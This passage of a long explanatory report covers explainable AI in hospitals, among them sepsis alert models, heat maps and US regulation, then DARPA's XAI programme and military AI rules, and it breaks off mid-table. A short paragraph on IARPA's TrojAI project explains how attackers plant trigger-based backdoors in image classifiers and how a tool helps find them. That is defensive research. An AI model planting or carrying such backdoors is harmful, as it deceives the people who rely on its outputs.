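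Much of this disagreement is about who is using the heat map, since a developer can rerun the model to test a hint from the map and a doctor cannot. Saporta's results support Ghassemi and colleagues' position on doctors, at least for small lesions on chest X-rays, but they are no reason for developers to stop using heat maps to look for faults.

The recommendation to rely on validation also has a problem, because companies have published little rigorous validation. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, an audit from August 2026, looked for registered trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 5 December 2025. It linked only 34 of them (2.5%) to a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of using stored data. Three devices had been tested for whether they improved patient outcomes. The audit relied on trial links in the FDA's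 summaries, so it may have missed trials that companies did not mention there.

Not every device needs such a trial. For software that outlines the prostate, comparing its outlines with those of experts may be enough. But a score used to decide who gets a biopsy can be accurate and still do harm, for instance if it leads doctors to find many slow-growing cancers that would never have made anyone ill. A heat map or a test on old images would not reveal this harm.

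Public documents for few US devices describe who was in their studies, so a hospital often can't tell from them whether a product has worked on patients like its own. It can partly check this by running the software on its own past X-rays with known diagnoses and comparing the results across scanners and patient groups, which requires no access to the model's code. If accuracy is much lower on the portable scanner, for example, heat maps for that scanner's images would be a sensible place for the company to start looking for the reason.

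## Sepsis alerts and other risk predictions in hospitals

Much of the AI in US hospitals runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which staff keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. The AI uses these data to score the risk that a patient will fall, return to hospital within a month or become dangerously ill. The best-studied of these scores predict sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* estimates that US hospitals treat 1.7 million adults for sepsis each year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

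The sepsis model in use from Epic Systems, the largest US supplier of electronic health record software, shows each patient's score with the factors that contributed to it. Sepsis Watch, in use at Duke University Hospital, gives no reasons for individual scores and relies instead on trained nurses and a one-page description of the model.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its model in 2018. It was a logistic regression with fixed weights, so each input's contribution is easy to calculate by multiplying its value by its weight, as with the three-factor credit score. The list of contributing factors can therefore match the model's calculation exactly. A nurse might see a score of 8 with a fast heart rate, a high white blood cell count and low blood pressure as the main factors. If the patient has just walked back from physiotherapy, the nurse can discount the heart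 rate.

The model was inaccurate even though its explanation was exact. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays (7%). The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within Epic's recommended range.

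| Result at a score of 6 or more | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Alerts | 6,971 (18% of all stays) |
| Correct alerts | 843 (33% of sepsis cases) |
| False alarms | 6,128 |
| Missed sepsis cases | 1,709 (67% of sepsis cases) |
| Correct alerts where the patient had not received timely antibiotics | 183 (7% of sepsis cases) |

There were about seven false alarms for every correct alert. The last row matters most for patients, because an alert about someone already receiving treatment adds little.

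Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning that hospitals do before they use the model. Tuning could have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but with fixed weights it could not have changed how the model ranked patients. In the study, a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it only 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported 76% to 83%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% on the same measure for tests elsewhere, so in the worst case the model did slightly worse than guessing.

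One suspected cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the score could rise after a doctor had acted. Lists of contributing factors could have exposed this fault, but only to someone who collected them from thousands of alerts and noticed how often antibiotics appeared, because a nurse reading one list at a time would see antibiotics as a plausible sign of infection.

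### The second version

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. More than 100 healthcare organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, were still using the original version.

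The 2026 study covered 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted the model to their own data. To compare the health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model would detect 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| Health system | Ranked a sepsis patient above another patient | Score needed for an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Median warning before staff acted |
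|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

The last column covers only correctly flagged patients, and "acted" means staff ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version performed better than the old one at every site. The old version's ranking figures ranged from 65% to 84%, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

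The 60% figure overstates the model's performance at some hospitals. The model cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis before it could do so. Counting those cases, the model would have flagged 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis there. Staff would also have received many repeated alerts, because the model recalculates each score every 15 minutes. For each alert that correctly predicted sepsis within 12 hours, between 20 and 34 others did not.

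Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated the results. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both orders. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.

The switch to trees also makes the reasons harder to trust, because they now depend on the choice of attribution method and baseline, as they do for boosted-tree credit models. Two hospitals that have each adjusted the model to their own patients could get different reasons for the same patient. The 2026 study tested the scores but not the lists of factors, so it doesn't show whether those lists are correct or help nurses dismiss false alarms faster.

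### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Sepsis Watch went into service in Duke's emergency department in November 2018. Its model is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's measurements in sequence as they arrive, and it estimates the chance of sepsis within the next four hours. Sendak and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, describe how the hospital uses it:

1. A nurse on the hospital's rapid response team watches a screen that sorts emergency patients by risk.
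2. When the model puts a patient at high risk, the nurse reviews that patient's chart.
3. The nurse phones the emergency doctor responsible for the patient, and they discuss the case.
4. The doctor decides whether to treat for sepsis.
5. If the doctor starts treatment, the nurse uses the screen to check that each step happens on time.

The emergency staff do not get pop-up alerts. Duke had tried an automated warning on its wards before, and nurses had mostly ignored it.

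Sendak and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on interpretability to make a medical model accountable. They recommend defining the clinical problem carefully, building relationships with the staff affected, respecting professional judgement and collecting feedback after launch. Their paper's title, "The Human Body Is a Black Box", refers to doctors' incomplete knowledge of how the body and many treatments work. Ghassemi and colleagues made a similar argument about paracetamol.

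Duke also gave staff a one-page "Model Facts" label, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* calls the first AI product label in healthcare. The label described the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. It warned staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation. It also stated that the model did not explain why a score was high, and that staff had to weigh the score against other clinical information.

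Doctors still asked for reasons, and the nurses supplied them. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020), a Data & Society study of the system, describes how nurses looked through the chart before calling a doctor so that they could explain why the patient might be at risk. They gave medical reasons to suspect sepsis, which may have differed from the factors that raised the model's score. Medical reasons are arguably more useful to a doctor deciding on treatment. But a nurse who knows the score is high may find support for it in almost any sick patient's chart. This chart review is a safeguard only if nurses feel free to conclude that an alert is wrong.

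The people who built Sepsis Watch wrote much of this account, and Duke paid for the system's development, though outside foundations funded the Data & Society research. The two systems also differ in too many ways for a comparison to be a fair test of explanation. Wong and colleagues note that Epic's second version generally scores lower than Sepsis Watch did in published results, but the two were tested on different patients. Duke's experience is good evidence that a hospital can put an unexplained model into routine use, but it does not establish that the staff would have done worse with a list of factors.

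### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reports that 61% of those hospitals tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% tested them for bias. About 79% of the hospitals with models got at least some from their EHR supplier, according to MedTech Dive, and just over half had built some themselves.

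A newer survey comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies EHR software. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their EHR in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It also distinguished hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some.

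| Test, among hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models, 2023 | Tested at least a few, 2023 | Tested all or most models, 2024 | Tested at least a few, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63% | 80% | 71% | 82% |
| Bias | 44% | 73% | 57% | 74% |

Nong's figures are close to the first column, and both studies drew on the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, so the 44% are probably the hospitals that tested most of their models for bias. Some of the other 56% also tested for bias, since 73% of hospitals tested at least a few models.

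In 2024, 15% of hospitals did not know whether they tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether they tested for bias. Very few said that they did no testing. The questionnaire usually went to the chief information officer, so some hospitals may run tests that this officer has not heard of, but such tests are unlikely to stop a bad model from being used.

In 2024, about 50% of all hospitals both used predictive AI and tested most of it for accuracy. About half of the hospitals that ONC approached responded, and ONC weighted the answers to correct for this. Predictive AI was much more common in hospitals in larger systems (86%) than in independent ones (37%). Large hospitals and those in systems were also more likely to test their models.

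In 2024, 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group responsible for evaluating it, and 66% had a dedicated committee or task force. ONC compares this shared responsibility with banking, where business staff, risk managers and auditors each check a model. A hospital could test the Epic model's accuracy without checking the factors it lists. The published results do not show how many models give reasons for their scores, or how many hospitals check those reasons.

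### When a doctor must be able to review the basis

US law gives software companies a reason to explain their products. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, which frees it from FDA review. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and the training provider CITI Program describe the conditions, all of which the software must meet:

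- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or published studies.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a healthcare professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The last condition does not require a feature attribution. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommended a plain description of the software's logic, data and clinical testing, along with the patient information it used and any that was missing. A points-based readmission risk score could easily meet this condition. It would be harder to meet with a neural network, because a general description of the network's training does not let a doctor work out why a particular patient scored 80.

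The independent-review condition is harder to meet for sepsis alerts because clinicians must act quickly. The FDA issued new guidance twice in January 2026, and the current version is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency now considers urgency when it applies this condition. The FDA's position is that a professional who has to act at once might not be able to review a suggestion independently, however well the software explains it. The agency is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it.

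An hour can matter in sepsis, and the FDA's 2022 guidance gave a sepsis alert as an example of software that counts as a device. Covington judges that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software has not changed. A company therefore probably cannot take a sepsis alert outside device regulation just by adding a list of factors. It can seek authorisation instead, as Prenosis did for its Sepsis ImmunoScore in 2024. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and its guidance is not binding. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on hospital AI, points out that many decision-support tools inside EHRs fall outside device review.

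The FDA's reasoning is sound for a patient who is deteriorating quickly, when a doctor has no time to question eight contributing factors. It applies less well when an alert comes seven hours before staff would otherwise have acted, which was the median at Michigan. Staff would then often have time to examine the patient and repeat a blood test, which checks the recommendation better than reading the model's reasons.

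### A federal label and its removal

Since 1 January 2025, a separate federal rule has required suppliers of certified EHR software to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply as part of it. The attributes include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, the data behind it and how well it performed in tests. ONC cited Duke's label several times in the rule, and Duke later added fields to its template to cover the attributes.

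Like the product information that Fehr and colleagues looked for in Europe, the attributes describe a tool in general, so a doctor cannot learn from them why it flagged a particular patient.

ONC will remove this requirement under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final version of a rule known as HTI-5, which was published in the official register on 28 October. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The attributes remain compulsory until then. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) adds that suppliers will no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools as a condition of certification. The $1.55 billion is the estimated saving from the whole rule, and much of it is unrelated to AI.

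ONC originally proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026) that compared the attributes to a nutrition label. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it finally dropped 14 and revised seven. ONC still removed the AI labels, even though most of the public comments on them opposed their removal.

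ONC gave three reasons, as Nonalgorithmic summarises them: clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules. Low use during care is a weak argument, because hospital committees need the labels more than bedside staff do. A committee could use a label to assess a tool before buying it, and later to compare the supplier's claims with the results on the hospital's own patients. For the first Epic model, a full account of its inputs and outside tests could have led a committee to ask why antibiotics were among the predictors.

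Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital system has the staff and bargaining power to insist on it, but a small independent hospital may have neither and is also less likely to run its own tests of the model.

### Whether explanations protect doctors from a bad model

The best experiment on this question used X-rays rather than sepsis scores. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from US hospitals. Each read nine written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. The cases included the patient's history, examination findings, test results and chest X-ray.

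The participants judged some cases without AI, some with an accurate model and some with a biased one. One biased version predicted a high likelihood of heart failure whenever a patient had a body mass index of 30 or more. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the models' predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. The heat maps for the biased versions highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive participant could have noticed the problem.

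| What the participants saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased models was much larger than the benefit from the accurate ones. Heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding), with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The trial therefore found no clear benefit from heat maps, but it did not rule out a moderate one. At the upper end of the interval, they would recover about seven of the eleven lost points, and a hospital would want that. The result does rule out full protection from these heat maps, because the interval stops well short of eleven points.

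Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, so many may not have known what to look for. The study also tested only heat maps, which can miss the relevant area even when the model is right, and a patch of colour over soft tissue is a vague clue. If the software had listed body mass index as the main reason for predicting heart failure, more doctors might have objected. Others might have accepted it, because obesity raises the risk. An experiment with lists of factors would be more relevant to sepsis alerts than another test of heat maps.

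Studies of explainable AI in healthcare often don't test it with users. For *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and narrowed 13,860 results to 274 papers on healthcare. They rejected 84 because nobody had tested the system with users, and another 39 because the researchers had not evaluated the explanation. After further exclusions, 82 user studies remained.

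The review is mainly a guide to designing such studies, so it does not provide an average effect on diagnosis or survival. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that most evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, an explanation that makes doctors trust a biased model more would score well on trust but harm patients.

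Studies in live care have tested whole alert systems. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients at MetroHealth to usual care or to care in which doctors and pharmacists saw alerts from the first Epic model. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alerts and 3.0 hours without. Boussina and colleagues (2024) compared outcomes before and after two San Diego emergency departments launched COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model. The in-hospital death rate among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, though other changes in care could have contributed.

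The MetroHealth result is surprising because the same model performed badly in Michigan. One likely reason is that a pharmacist who sees an alert can arrange for antibiotics to be started, so even a mediocre risk score can speed up treatment. This supports Duke's emphasis on who receives an alert and what they do next.

Neither study compared the same alert with and without its reasons. A hospital that already uses Epic's second version could do this by hiding the list of factors for a random half of its patients. It would need to measure how soon patients with sepsis received antibiotics and how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics they did not need. If the list only made staff more willing to believe the score, showing it would lead them to give antibiotics sooner and more often, whether or not patients had sepsis. If it helped staff tell correct alerts from false ones, fewer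 patients would get unnecessary antibiotics, and those with sepsis would not wait longer for treatment.

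## The DARPA explainable AI programme, 2017 to 2021

Armed forces also need to know whether explanations help the person who receives an alert. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research for the US military, ran a programme to build learning systems that explain their outputs and to test the explanations in many experiments with users. In the two studies described below, explanations helped people do a task or describe a system, but did not make them reliably better at predicting what the system would do next.

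DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives two examples of users. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that searches huge data sets. Many of the recommendations are false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which to pursue and which to report as evidence. A test operator of a new autonomous vehicle has to decide which missions to give it, sometimes in conditions its designers never planned for. DARPA wanted such users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their systems. Trust has to be appropriate because an operator who trusts a faulty drone more after reading a good explanation is worse off.

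### Teams, problems and test plan

Work on the programme began in May 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) lists 11 teams that built systems, one team of psychologists, and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Five of the 11 teams worked on data analysis, such as recognising events in video. Three worked on autonomy, using simulated vehicles and agents that play games, and three worked on both.

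DARPA suggested that teams alter a deep neural network so that it learned features people can name, build a model that people can understand from the start, or query a black-box model from outside, as LIME does. The agency assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain, which Rudin disputes.

Some of the programme's own results also count against that assumption. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a talk from July 2021, the programme's second manager, Turek, describes a method from the University of California, Berkeley. It compares the evidence behind an image classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and can correct the decision if the two don't match. Accuracy rose from 87.5% to 88.9% on types of aircraft and from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds. These gains are small, but they came from a technique that researchers first developed for explanation.

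The plan for the first evaluations was to compare users under four conditions: with explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a standard system that could not produce explanations. DARPA had intended to set the teams common problems in the second phase, but decided that a wider variety of problems would be more valuable. The evaluator scored how well each team had designed its user studies. This probably improved the studies, but it left no fair way to rank the methods, because tasks as different as a video search and a war game have no common score.

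### Searching a video

One team led by the University of Texas at Dallas built a system that finds activities in video. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested it on cooking videos, which anyone can follow. A neural network labels the actions, objects and places in each frame, and a second, interpretable model estimates which combinations are likely over time. The explanations come from the second model, which was also slightly more accurate than the network alone.

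Participants watched a video and answered a question such as "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" Most also saw the system's yes-or-no answer. The explanation marked the relevant moments with bars under the video, which participants could click to jump to those moments. It also gave a score for each action, object and place, and listed the three most likely combinations.

The researchers recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and put 40 in each of four groups. Everyone answered 20 questions, and the system was right on 16 of them.

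| What participants saw with the video | Errors, compared with the answer-only group | Time per question, compared with the answer-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The system's answer only | – | – |
| The answer with a true explanation | Fewer | Less |
| The answer with a false explanation | More | Less |

The system's answers did not help significantly on their own, but true explanations did. The bars may account for much of the benefit, because people could use them to go straight to the moment that could settle the question. A credit officer cannot check a list of Shapley values this way.

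The false explanations belonged to other questions, so a bar might have led to someone washing a carrot when the question was about an orange. People who saw them made more errors than people who had only the video. They also disagreed with the system more often than the other groups did, even though it was right 80% of the time. Mismatches like these are easy to notice, though, and a plausible false explanation might instead lead people to trust the system too much.

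Participants who had seen the system's answers then predicted how it would answer 20 new questions. Those who had seen true explanations did no better than the rest. Nourani and colleagues suspect that people had seen too few of the system's mistakes to learn where it fails. Learning this would be even harder for an analyst, who may never find out whether a report was right, because participants saw the correct answer after each of the first 20 questions.

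The order in which people see a system's successes and failures also matters. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports that in a follow-up by members of the same team, people who saw the system's strengths first were more prone to automation bias and made significantly more errors. Opening a demonstration with a system's best results may therefore train its operators poorly.

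### Predicting an agent's next move

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) addressed the autonomy problem by studying an agent that controls a tank in a simple war game. Each turn, the tank must attack one of four areas. It gains points for damaging enemy forts and loses them for damaging friendly ones. The agent had learned by reinforcement learning, playing 30,000 games and adjusting its choices to raise its score.

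Agents of this kind usually predict one number for each action, the total of future points. The team at Oregon State University made theirs predict each type of points separately and add them up:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{c}Q_c(s,a)$$

Here *s* is the state of the game, *a* is an action, and *Q<sub>c</sub>* is the prediction for points of type *c*. The agent takes the action with the highest total. With invented numbers, a choice between two forts might look like this:

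| Predicted future points | Attack the large fort | Attack the small fort |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to enemy forts | +30 | +20 |
| Destruction of enemy forts | +60 | +35 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −50 | −5 |
| Total | +40 | +50 |

The agent attacks the small fort because of the expected damage to friendly forts in the third row, which the totals alone do not show. Without that row, the large fort would score higher, by 90 to 55. The team showed these predictions to users as bars. The bars add up exactly to the number that determines the agent's choice, so unlike Shapley values, they do not depend on a baseline. However, each bar still comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret.

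The second kind of explanation was a saliency map. The software altered one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the prediction changed. Brighter colours marked the properties that had a larger effect.

The participants were 124 students with no training in AI, most of whom had played strategy games. Depending on their group, they saw the reward bars, the saliency maps, both, or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice along with any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts.

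Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. No group got better at predicting the agent's decisions with practice, and none predicted best throughout. On three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. For one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

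The bars did help some people find a real fault. The agent often predicted heavy losses from hitting its own side even when it was attacking an enemy, because it had sometimes acted at random during training and hit friendly objects. Eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. In the table above, an exaggerated −50 would make the agent pass up the better target.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen found in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) that researchers often draw unfalsifiable conclusions from saliency maps. After testing three types of map on Atari games, they recommended using them to explore an agent's behaviour rather than to explain it.

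### A review procedure from the Army

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent the Oregon team built next, for a game based on StarCraft II. The agent predicts how play will develop and searches through possible moves, and its explanation showed part of this search as a tree. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 comments about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanation. The other 11, whose agent did not look ahead, made 20.

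The researchers noticed that participants had to work out how to study the agent as well as study it. They therefore adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. At each decision, the user writes down what should happen, watches what happens, uses the tree to explain why, and records what they learned.

In a further experiment, people who followed this procedure found more of the agent's reasoning flaws than people who had the same explanations but not the procedure, and fewer of the flaws they reported were mistaken. This is probably the programme's most practical result for a test operator, because it suggests that an organisation can get more from its existing explanations by changing how staff use them. However, the participants were experienced gamers, not soldiers assessing equipment their lives might depend on.

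### Measuring what users understand

The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and two partner organisations. It began by reviewing the philosophical and psychological literature on explanation, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out for the programme. The team then proposed that a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model (their idea of how the system works). A better mental model would then improve their performance and help them trust the system when they should.

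The team wanted researchers to measure each step separately because one step can succeed while the next fails. A drone operator might find an explanation clear and still believe, wrongly, that the drone can recognise civilian vehicles at night. Researchers could detect this mistake by testing the operator's mental model of the drone, but not by surveying satisfaction.

In one such test, users describe how the system works, and in another they predict what it will do in new cases. The Oregon team used both tests, and people given both explanations gave better descriptions but not consistently better predictions. In the video study, people worked faster and more accurately with true explanations but were no better at predicting what the system would do. Whether an explanation "improves understanding" can therefore depend on the test.

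After a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues argue that prediction tests have another weakness, because the usual way of scoring them can mislead. For example, an agent might value one target at 50 points, a second at 49 and a third at 5. Someone who predicts that it will choose the second has nearly understood the agent, but scores zero, the same as someone who predicts the third.

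DARPA had also asked for a computational model that would predict how well an explanation would work before anyone tested it on people. This proved too difficult, and the team produced descriptive models instead. Developers still have to run user studies to find out whether an explanation helps.

### When explanations helped

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, roughly 10,800 of them without supervision, for example online. According to Turek's summary of the lessons, users preferred systems that gave explanations, but explanations improved their performance only if the task was hard enough. On four of the 14 decisions in the tank game, for example, at least three-quarters of the people without explanations predicted correctly, so there was little left to improve.

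Mental effort could also cancel out the benefit, as it apparently did for the participants who ran out of time. Turek adds that measurements can change over time, so a result from a single session may not hold after months of use.

According to Turek, explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This would be the most valuable finding for an operator, but it does not hold for every method. In the X-ray trial, heat maps did not clearly protect doctors from a biased model. Turek's lessons are rules of thumb, because he gives no effect sizes and the underlying studies involved very different tasks.

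Some teams treated higher trust as a success in itself. Charles River Analytics, which had a four-year contract worth close to $8 million, built software that explains a game-playing agent's decisions through counterfactuals, such as how much healthier an enemy would have had to be for the agent to retreat. The company reports that the software increased users' trust, but DARPA wanted users to trust a system more only where that was appropriate.

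### Toolkits and transfers

The programme produced many papers and an open collection of software and data called XAITK. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists a self-driving controller that explains its actions in words, a system that answers questions about images, and data sets for testing explanations. Anyone can use these materials, so their publication does not show that a military unit has used them.

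Turek describes two collaborations outside the programme. One was with TrojAI, a project on image classifiers with backdoors. It was run by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body. An attacker plants a backdoor during training so that the classifier gives a wrong answer whenever an image contains a trigger, such as a patch of colour. A tool from Carnegie Mellon University helped people find likely triggers and test them. As of September 2020, a person with the tool did better than automated systems.

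In the other collaboration, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained the output of software that detects collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. They did this by showing similar images from the software's training data. Both collaborations were relevant to the military, but neither put a system into military service.

DARPA had transfer in mind, and told teams to budget for trips to Washington in the programme's last two years for possible "transition discussions". DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a web page from the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, describes the programme and names DARPA as its sponsor. The page shows that the office was interested in the programme, but does not show that it had adopted anything from it.

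To document a transfer, a source would need to identify the military system, the component that came from the programme and, preferably, the unit using it. If a thorough search found no such source, one could say that there is no public record of a transfer. That would not show that no transfer took place, because military software can be classified, and a contractor can reuse open code or an idea from a paper without announcing it. The collaborations and the web page do not justify that stronger conclusion either.

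### Research success and operational need

There is a good case that the programme succeeded as research. DARPA largely got the prototypes, toolkits and better understanding of explanation it had asked for, though not the computational model. It also paid for experiments with people, which the field had neglected. Nourani and colleagues cite a survey which argued that 95% of papers on explainable AI concentrated on the accuracy of algorithms rather than on meaningful human uses. The experiments showed that a false explanation can be worse than none, which developers could not have learned by measuring the model alone.

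The programme arguably left the operational need unmet. The test operator in the 2016 call has to predict how a system will behave on future missions, but explanations did not reliably improve predictions in either the video study or the tank game. The participants were online workers and students, who watched kitchen videos or played a simple game. At least one team, led by the Palo Alto Research Center, planned to test its system on drone operators and analysts, who would have been much closer to the intended users.

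The lack of agreed measures is also a practical problem for armed forces. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), programme participants describe how hard it was to find reasonable quantitative measures for their user studies. Without such measures, a military buyer can require a supplier to provide explanations, but can hardly specify how much the explanations must improve an operator's decisions.

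The second case is a fair criticism of the prototypes as military tools, but a less fair one of DARPA, whose job is early-stage research. Before using a prototype, an armed force would still have to test it with its own crews in the conditions where they would rely on it.

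## Military AI in service

DARPA's explanation programme began in 2017, the same year the Pentagon set up Maven, a project that uses machine learning to find objects in drone video and other imagery. US forces now use Maven when they choose what to attack. Its users can compare a detection with the image it came from, but the official description mentions no explanation of why the software marked that object. Defence rules require people to understand AI systems, but they mostly concern the system in general and give an operator no clear right to the reasons for a single output.

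### What the rules require people to understand

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. One of them, traceability, says that "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it works in operations, and should be able to audit its data sources, methods and documentation. The principle does not require an explanation method, so a developer with good records of the training images could satisfy much of it even if nobody could interpret the network.

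Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets an operator has chosen (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise what the directive calls appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force.

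The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) states that weapons should use technologies and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain, and that trained operators should find the controls easy to understand. The controls must show the weapon's status and give operators a clear way to switch functions on and off. An operator could learn from such a display that a missile is searching for targets, but not why it selects one vehicle over another.

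| Rule | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US principle of traceability (2020) | Relevant personnel understand the technology and can audit its data and design | Still part of the Pentagon's guidance on Responsible AI, a term that a January 2026 strategy redefined |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Relevant staff can explain the technology, and operators can understand the controls | The president ordered an update by early September 2026, but no new text appears to be public |
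| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | AI applications are appropriately understandable and transparent, with review and validation | In place, after NATO revised its principles in July 2024 |
| UK's JSP 936 (2024) | Staff understand AI systems and their outputs well enough for their role | In place since November 2024 |

The Cove, a professional website of the Australian Army, compares what the NATO and UK documents require of the humans in charge. NATO calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the UK for "appropriate human oversight". Of the four rules, only NATO's has "explainability" in its name, but each member country decides what counts as appropriately understandable.

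JSP 936 implements the UK's 2022 policy *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, which acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. The policy requires staff to be able to audit either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people accountable for the system. A UK commander could therefore accept a black-box system because of good test results, much as medical regulators do.

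None of these texts has a full list of who must understand what, but together they imply a division of this kind:

| Person | What they need to understand |
|---|---|
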